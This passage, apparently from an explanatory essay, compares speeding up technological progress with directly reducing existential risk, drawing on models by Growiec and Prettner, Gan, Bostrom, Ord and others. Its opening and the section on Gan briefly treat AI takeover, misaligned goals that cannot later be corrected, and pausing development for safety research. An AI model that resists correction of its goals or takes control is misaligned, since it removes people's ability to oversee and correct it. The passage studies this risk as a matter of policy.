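where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong at that point, and p₄ that initially good goals can't be corrected later. If all four are 50%, the total is about 19%. The two economists offer such numbers only as illustrations, since they know of no expert estimates of the separate steps.

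Growiec and Prettner's main result is that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety, and that the world currently invests far too little. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. That preference depends on there being a limit to how good wealth can make life. Suppose life is already 80% as good as it could ever be. Unlimited wealth would then improve it by a quarter, which couldn't justify an extinction risk above 20%. If the benefits of wealth have no limit, enough growth can outweigh the risk, as in one version of Jones's AI model. Even then, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay a great deal for safety.

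The planner in this model chooses whether to develop the technology and how much to spend on making it safe, but not how fast to develop it. The result therefore supports safety research but doesn't show whether a one-year delay would help. If the AI's goals have to be right before it takes over, a delay helps only to the extent that safety researchers make progress in the meantime.

### When nobody knows how fast safety research works

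Gan makes that rate of progress the central unknown. In this model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later AI system. A month's pause in development changes cumulative risk through two effects, and the net saving is

m × R − w

Here m is the protection gained in a month of safety research, R is the cumulative risk still ahead, and w is the risk of spending another month with the current system.

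At the start of Gan's 18-month scenario, R is about 1.39 (a 75% chance of catastrophe), m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the risk by about 0.117. The pause would still break even if safety research were fifty times less productive. By about month 16, a month's pause increases the risk, because the current system is much more dangerous and little of the risk is still ahead.

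(This assumes that development afterwards continues exactly as it would have done. The earlier result, in which an early pause helped even with useless safety research, came from computing power that kept growing during the pause.)

Extra computing power helps safety research less than extra time does. Gan assumes that half of the usual growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half has diminishing returns to it. Under these assumptions, giving safety research twenty times its usual share of computing power makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

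The value of early research also depends on whether it still applies to later systems. If it does, and research is equally productive throughout, a year's pause works best if it starts immediately, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, and research on the most advanced systems is three times as productive, the best pause starts after about nine months and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe.

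Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both the monthly risk and the delay. In the scenario, the delay can last at most one year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would need to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

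One plan keeps the chance of catastrophe at 8% or less if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory puts all its computing power into safety for the first year. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If productivity matched the assumed level, a plan with seven and a half months of initial safety research would also leave an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers would lose 4.1% of the value.

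Gan assumes that the laboratory follows the rules and that an inspector can measure the danger. In practice, a laboratory could label work as safety research when it makes its systems more capable, and the AI Futures Project warns that the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart. The assumed productivity of safety research is also uncertain, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of it removes. Gan chose the value to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict safety rules could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

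## Is speeding up progress a better use of effort than reducing the risk directly?

Anyone who works on faster progress could work on lowering the hazard rate instead. Both efforts protect the same future, so its enormous size is no reason to prefer either one. Spending money on a one-year advance worth 100 u₀ would be the wrong choice if the same money could gain 400 u₀ in another way.

### Ten million years of delay

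In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. Stars are already giving off energy that nobody uses and that can't be recovered later. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people living for about a century, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. If computers powered by those stars could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

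Bostrom thinks utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should simply minimise existential risk, even though this argument seems to overwhelmingly favour speed. The future lives at stake also depend on humanity surviving to settle the supercluster. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. In a future of a billion equally good years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the total value, while an extra percentage point of existential risk loses a hundredth in expectation, as much as ten million years of delay.

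(Many writers now use his title for the value that extinction would destroy. As the encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste* points out, Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

Minimising existential risk can mean speeding up progress. If progress would remove an existential risk of 0.01% a year, a year's delay loses a ten-thousandth of the future's expected value through the extra risk. That is 100,000 times the billionth lost through unused stars. Bostrom's argument shows that the loss from unused stars hardly matters, but it doesn't settle whether faster progress is a good way to reduce the risk.

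### Galaxies moving out of reach

Delay also permanently reduces how much of the universe humanity can reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, which carries distant galaxies beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth too late, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that humanity can still affect about 20 billion galaxies, all within 16.5 billion light years. That distance shrinks by about one light year every year, so each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach.

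Three galaxies contain a vast number of stars, but they are a tiny share of the total.

| Delay in setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

The yearly loss is about one part in 5 billion. Ord thinks a year's wait would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chance of reaching the launch date by even that much. The wait would also be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by a third of that amount, because the volume a spacecraft can reach grows with the cube of its speed. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects a "grand strategy of haste" for the same reason.

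Even flood basalt eruptions, which pose an extinction risk of up to 1 in 20 million a year, could threaten 250 times as much of the future each year as the expansion of space removes. Christiano thought the resources lost to expansion were at least a few orders of magnitude less important than other reasons for faster progress.

These figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. Ord notes that this is the most widely accepted model, though not settled science.

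### An advance against a gain in survival

Ord's chapter on humanity's trajectory compares speeding up progress and reducing risk on a common scale. He plots the value of each moment against time, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future, and the value of an action is the area it adds.

Advancing progress shifts the curve to the left. A lasting "gain" raises the curve by the same amount in every future year. Saving a species might do this for someone who values every year of its existence. An "enhancement" raises every future year by the same percentage, which might happen if humanity permanently adopted better values. Reducing existential risk has almost the same effect as an enhancement, because it raises the expected value of the whole future by a percentage.

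Suppose the present year is worth 1 u₀, life soon improves to a high level and stays there, and, for simplicity, the advances skip no risk. The table shows how the value of each change depends on how long the future lasts and how good it is.

| Change | 1 million years at 10 u₀ | 10 million years at 10 u₀ | 1 million years at 100 u₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advance, end on a fixed date | 9 u₀ | 9 u₀ | 99 u₀ |
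| One-year advance, end at a fixed stage | −1 u₀ | −1 u₀ | −1 u₀ |
| Lasting gain of 0.001 u₀ a year | 1,000 u₀ | 10,000 u₀ | 1,000 u₀ |
| Every year 0.01% better | 1,000 u₀ | 10,000 u₀ | 10,000 u₀ |
| Survival 0.01% more likely | 1,000 u₀ | 10,000 u₀ | 10,000 u₀ |

An advance, unlike the other changes, is worth no more in a longer future. When most of the future is much better than the present and the end comes on a fixed date, an advance beats a gain in survival roughly when

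years gained / years in humanity's future > proportional gain in S

If humanity would otherwise last a million years, about the lifespan of a typical species, advancing progress by one year is as good as raising the chance of survival by a millionth of its current value. Raising that chance from 80% to 81% is a relative increase of 1.25%, which is as good as an advance of 12,500 years. Ord thinks the one-in-a-million increase would be much easier to achieve than the one-year advance.

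This comparison undervalues progress if the skipped year is dangerous. If progress would eventually end an extinction risk of 0.01% a year, a one-year advance would be worth as much as reducing extinction risk by about 101 parts in a million. At Ord's own estimate of total risk, the equivalent reduction would be about 1,800 parts in a million (0.18 percentage points), provided that progress would eventually end all of that risk and that all of it accrues with time. Direct work could still be the better use of effort. Ord reckons that a year's advance may take as much effort as everyone alive makes in a year, and if all those people worked on safety instead, they could surely cut the risk by more than 0.18 percentage points.

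The effects of reducing risk are also more likely to last. If one laboratory doesn't make a discovery, another probably will a few years later, so a discovery seldom improves the whole future. But nobody can reverse extinction. Ord concludes that work on progress is unlikely to do more long-run good than work on existential risk unless it also changes which kinds of progress happen, for example by speeding up defensive technologies or collective wisdom.

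### What each option costs

Making all progress 1% faster for one year removes as much risk as cutting that year's extinction risk by 1%, so we can compare their costs. Christiano thought it would be surprising if faster progress were cheaper, given how much the world already spends on each.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2025) estimates that the world spent $2.87 trillion on research and development in 2024, in 2015 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. If the pace of progress is proportional to this spending, making progress 1% faster for a year would cost about $29 billion. It would probably cost more, because extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on institutions that research budgets don't pay for.

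An extra 1% is also small compared with the ordinary growth of research. World spending rose by about 3% in 2024, a rate that adds 1% about every four months without any help from philanthropists. Companies do most of the research. OECD's *Overall R&D growth stable, government R&D budgets decline and reorient towards defence* (2026) puts the business share at 73% across its member countries, most of which are rich. Companies already have a reason to pay for research because they can sell the results.

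Much less is spent directly on reducing existential risk. Ord estimated it at about $100 million in 2020, not counting regulation and much else. Another $100 million would be about 1/287 of the cost of making progress 1% faster, so it would only have to cut the year's hazard by about one part in 29,000 to do as much good per dollar.

However, whether direct work is better depends on which danger it addresses. Planetary defence, the work of finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them, can remove at most the 1 in 12 million yearly risk from impacts. If progress would eventually end all the non-AI risks in Ord's estimate, which total about 0.077% a year, and all of them are state risks, then making progress 1% faster for a year would remove about 90 times as much risk as preventing every large impact that year. On these assumptions, a planetary defence programme that worked perfectly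 would be the better choice only if it cost less than about $310 million a year. Christiano's comparison therefore favours direct work only if that work addresses the larger dangers, or if asteroids and other natural events are the only dangers that progress would remove. For natural dangers, he suggested preparing for severe climate disruption, because asteroids and volcanoes would both do most of their damage that way.

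For the larger dangers, Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion would cut a decade's risk of 1.85% by at least 0.1 percentage points. That initial risk is equivalent to about 0.187% a year. At the same cost per unit of risk, cutting one year's risk by 1% would take about $7.5 billion, roughly a quarter of the $29 billion needed to make progress 1% faster.

Direct work's fourfold advantage is smaller than the contrast between $100 million and $2.87 trillion suggests, and it relies on an estimate of what safety spending could achieve. But the comparison also makes assumptions that favour progress, since it treats the whole hazard as state risk, which progress will end. If a year's advance took a year of everyone's work, its cost would be closer to the world's total consumption of more than $70 trillion, and direct work would be about 90 times cheaper.

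### Can we steer?

The commenter's best reply was that people know how to speed up progress but haven't shown that they can reliably steer it. They also asked whether work on particular risks would have done more good than general progress in 1800 or 1900. Few people in 1800 could have named the dangers of the twentieth century, but better science would have helped against almost any danger. Another participant answered that improving how institutions make decisions would almost certainly have done more good than work on specific risks, and might also have done more than general progress. They suggested international cooperation and better practices in governments and legal systems, but admitted that easy, concrete opportunities are hard to find because people have usually taken them already. The commenter found it unclear what such work would mean in practice.

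This doubt is reasonable for institutional reform but much weaker for tasks such as tracking asteroids or stockpiling vaccines. It also applies to speeding up progress. The examples of successful acceleration mostly concern particular fields, whereas the long-run argument depends on the dangerous and protective parts of civilisation advancing together. Without knowing which kinds of research are protective, no one can be confident that speeding up research will reduce the risk.

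Suppose reducing the risk directly takes about a quarter of the resources that speeding up progress does for the same benefit. If speeding up progress is certain to work as estimated, direct work is still the better choice as long as its own chance of working is above about 26%. If speeding up progress has only a 50% chance of working, direct work needs a chance above about 13%.

Christiano also pointed out that the money doesn't have to go to either option now. Someone who finds no good way to reduce risk could save the money and pay for faster progress later, when the hazard may be higher. The commenter accepted the point, but thought there were better ways than a savings account to make resources available for a future danger.

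### What living people gain

Speeding up progress and reducing risk directly have equal long-run value if they lower cumulative risk by the same amount, but they affect people alive today differently. Clancy's estimate on The Abundance and Growth Blog that one year of 2.1% growth is worth a trillion dollars gives a sense of the difference. The estimate also assumes that medical progress speeds up by the same proportion.

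If progress is 5% faster for one year, income per head is about $90 a year higher than it would have been. Over the 25 working years that the average American has left, across 340 million people, this adds up to $765 billion. Life expectancy, which normally rises by about 0.1 years every year, rises by an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. Clancy values that at $479 billion, using the US health department's lowest value for a year of life, $282,000. The total is about $1.2 trillion, so a 1% faster year is worth about $240 billion.

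We can value a cut in extinction risk in the same way. If the average American has about 40 years left to live, cutting the risk by 0.00187 percentage points (1% of 0.187%) saves about 250,000 years of American life on average, worth about $72 billion.

| | Progress 1% faster for a year | The year's hazard cut by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the world | $29 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Fall in cumulative risk | 0.0019 percentage points | 0.0019 percentage points |
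| Value to Americans alive today | $240 billion | $72 billion |
| Value to them per dollar spent | $8 | $10 |
| Long-run value if W is 1 million u₀ | 19 u₀ | 19 u₀ |

Faster progress is worth more than three times as much to living Americans as reducing the risk directly, but it costs nearly four times as much. It returns about $8 per dollar spent, compared with about $10 for reducing the risk, and the inputs are far too rough for that difference to mean anything. Both look like excellent investments even without counting people in the distant future, so a government that cares only about its own citizens has good reason to pay for both.

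Even a slight concern for later generations breaks the tie in favor of reducing the risk directly. If W is a million u₀ and each future person counts for only one ten-thousandth as much as a living one, direct work does more than twice as much good per dollar as speeding up progress. If future people count equally, it does almost four times as much.

### If only existing people count

In 2003, Bostrom considered the "person-affecting" view that we have no reason to bring more happy people into existence, and that our duties are mainly to people who exist already or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, by perhaps 40 years each on average. The loss is then about 40 u₀ instead of a million, and removing a hazard of 0.187% for one year is worth about 27 days of life per person. Bostrom thought extinction would then belong in the same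 broad category as poverty, hunger and disease, and that it would be hard to say which to work on.

He thought speed could become much more important if advanced technology could stop ageing, because some people now alive might then live long enough to enjoy a vastly better future. He considered it unreasonable to put the chance of that below about 1%. These people would need humanity to survive, but they would also need the technology to arrive before they died.

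Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through this argument for AI far more capable than any human. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it worked as hoped, its medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

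(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for someone with a fatal illness, because everyone now alive will die without a breakthrough of this kind.

In this argument, the rate of ordinary death replaces the existential hazard rate. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant 2.5% chance of death each year, about 13 times the 0.187% existential hazard. The 2.5% figure overstates the immediate loss from delay, because death rates are lower now and will rise as people age. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year, which is roughly four times the existential hazard.

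If general progress brought an end to ageing a year closer, living people would therefore gain between four and thirteen times as much from a year's advance as from removing one year's existential risk, which is enough to match or outweigh the fourfold difference in cost. But if we take the thirteenfold figure and set W at a million u₀, reducing the risk directly is better again once each future person counts for more than about 0.5% as much as a living one.

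Even someone who cares only about existing people may want to wait for safer technology. Suppose launching AI today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research lowers that chance by a tenth every year. Under Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans, the best delay for existing people is about nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Someone who gives future people the same weight as existing people, and thinks waiting adds a 0.1% existential risk each year, should wait about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1%. Bostrom finds that the best delay for existing people is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and pause briefly before putting it fully to use.

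Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view only for this analysis, and leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work. One reader went further and thought we should usually act for the billions of people alive now or soon to be born, instead of treating them as negligible because of speculation about the next few million years. On that view, pausing AI would mainly deny people medical advances. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that the race to build superintelligence could kill him before he is 65. People who care mainly about those alive today can therefore disagree about speed because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

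### Discounting

A discount rate reduces the value of the distant future for everyone, including people alive today. Suppose extinction risk is 0.187% a year for 200 years and then zero for a million years, and that life gets 1% better each year until the danger ends. Suppose also that both the risk and the quality of life depend only on the stage of progress.

| Discount rate per year | Removing this year's hazard | One-year advance | Advance as a multiple of removing the hazard |
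|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 u₀ | 9,500 u₀ | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 94 u₀ | 98 u₀ | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 8.6 u₀ | 12.2 u₀ | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0.44 u₀ | 1.8 u₀ | 4.1 |
| 2% | 0.15 u₀ | 0.77 u₀ | 5.1 |

Without discounting, almost all the value of either option comes from the million safe years. At a 2% discount rate, those years hardly count, and most of the remaining value comes from improvements in life over the next century or so, which an advance brings forward and safety work doesn't. If the advance costs nearly four times as much as the safety work, it becomes the better choice once the discount rate reaches about 0.9%. At the 2% rate that many economists use, speeding up progress is therefore better, though not by much.

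Discounting can favour delay when speed itself is dangerous. With a 3% discount rate, Bostrom finds that existing people should generally wait longer for superintelligence, because discounting removes most of the value of the extra centuries of life but barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. If life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, discounting can again favour an earlier launch.

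The choice between progress and safety may therefore depend on whether we should discount at all. Ord accepts discounting money, because people can invest it and because it is worth less to them as they grow richer, but neither reason applies to well-being itself. The chance that nobody will be alive to benefit is a better reason for discounting well-being, but the hazard rate already accounts for it. That leaves impatience, but Ord cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when other people, including future generations, received a benefit.
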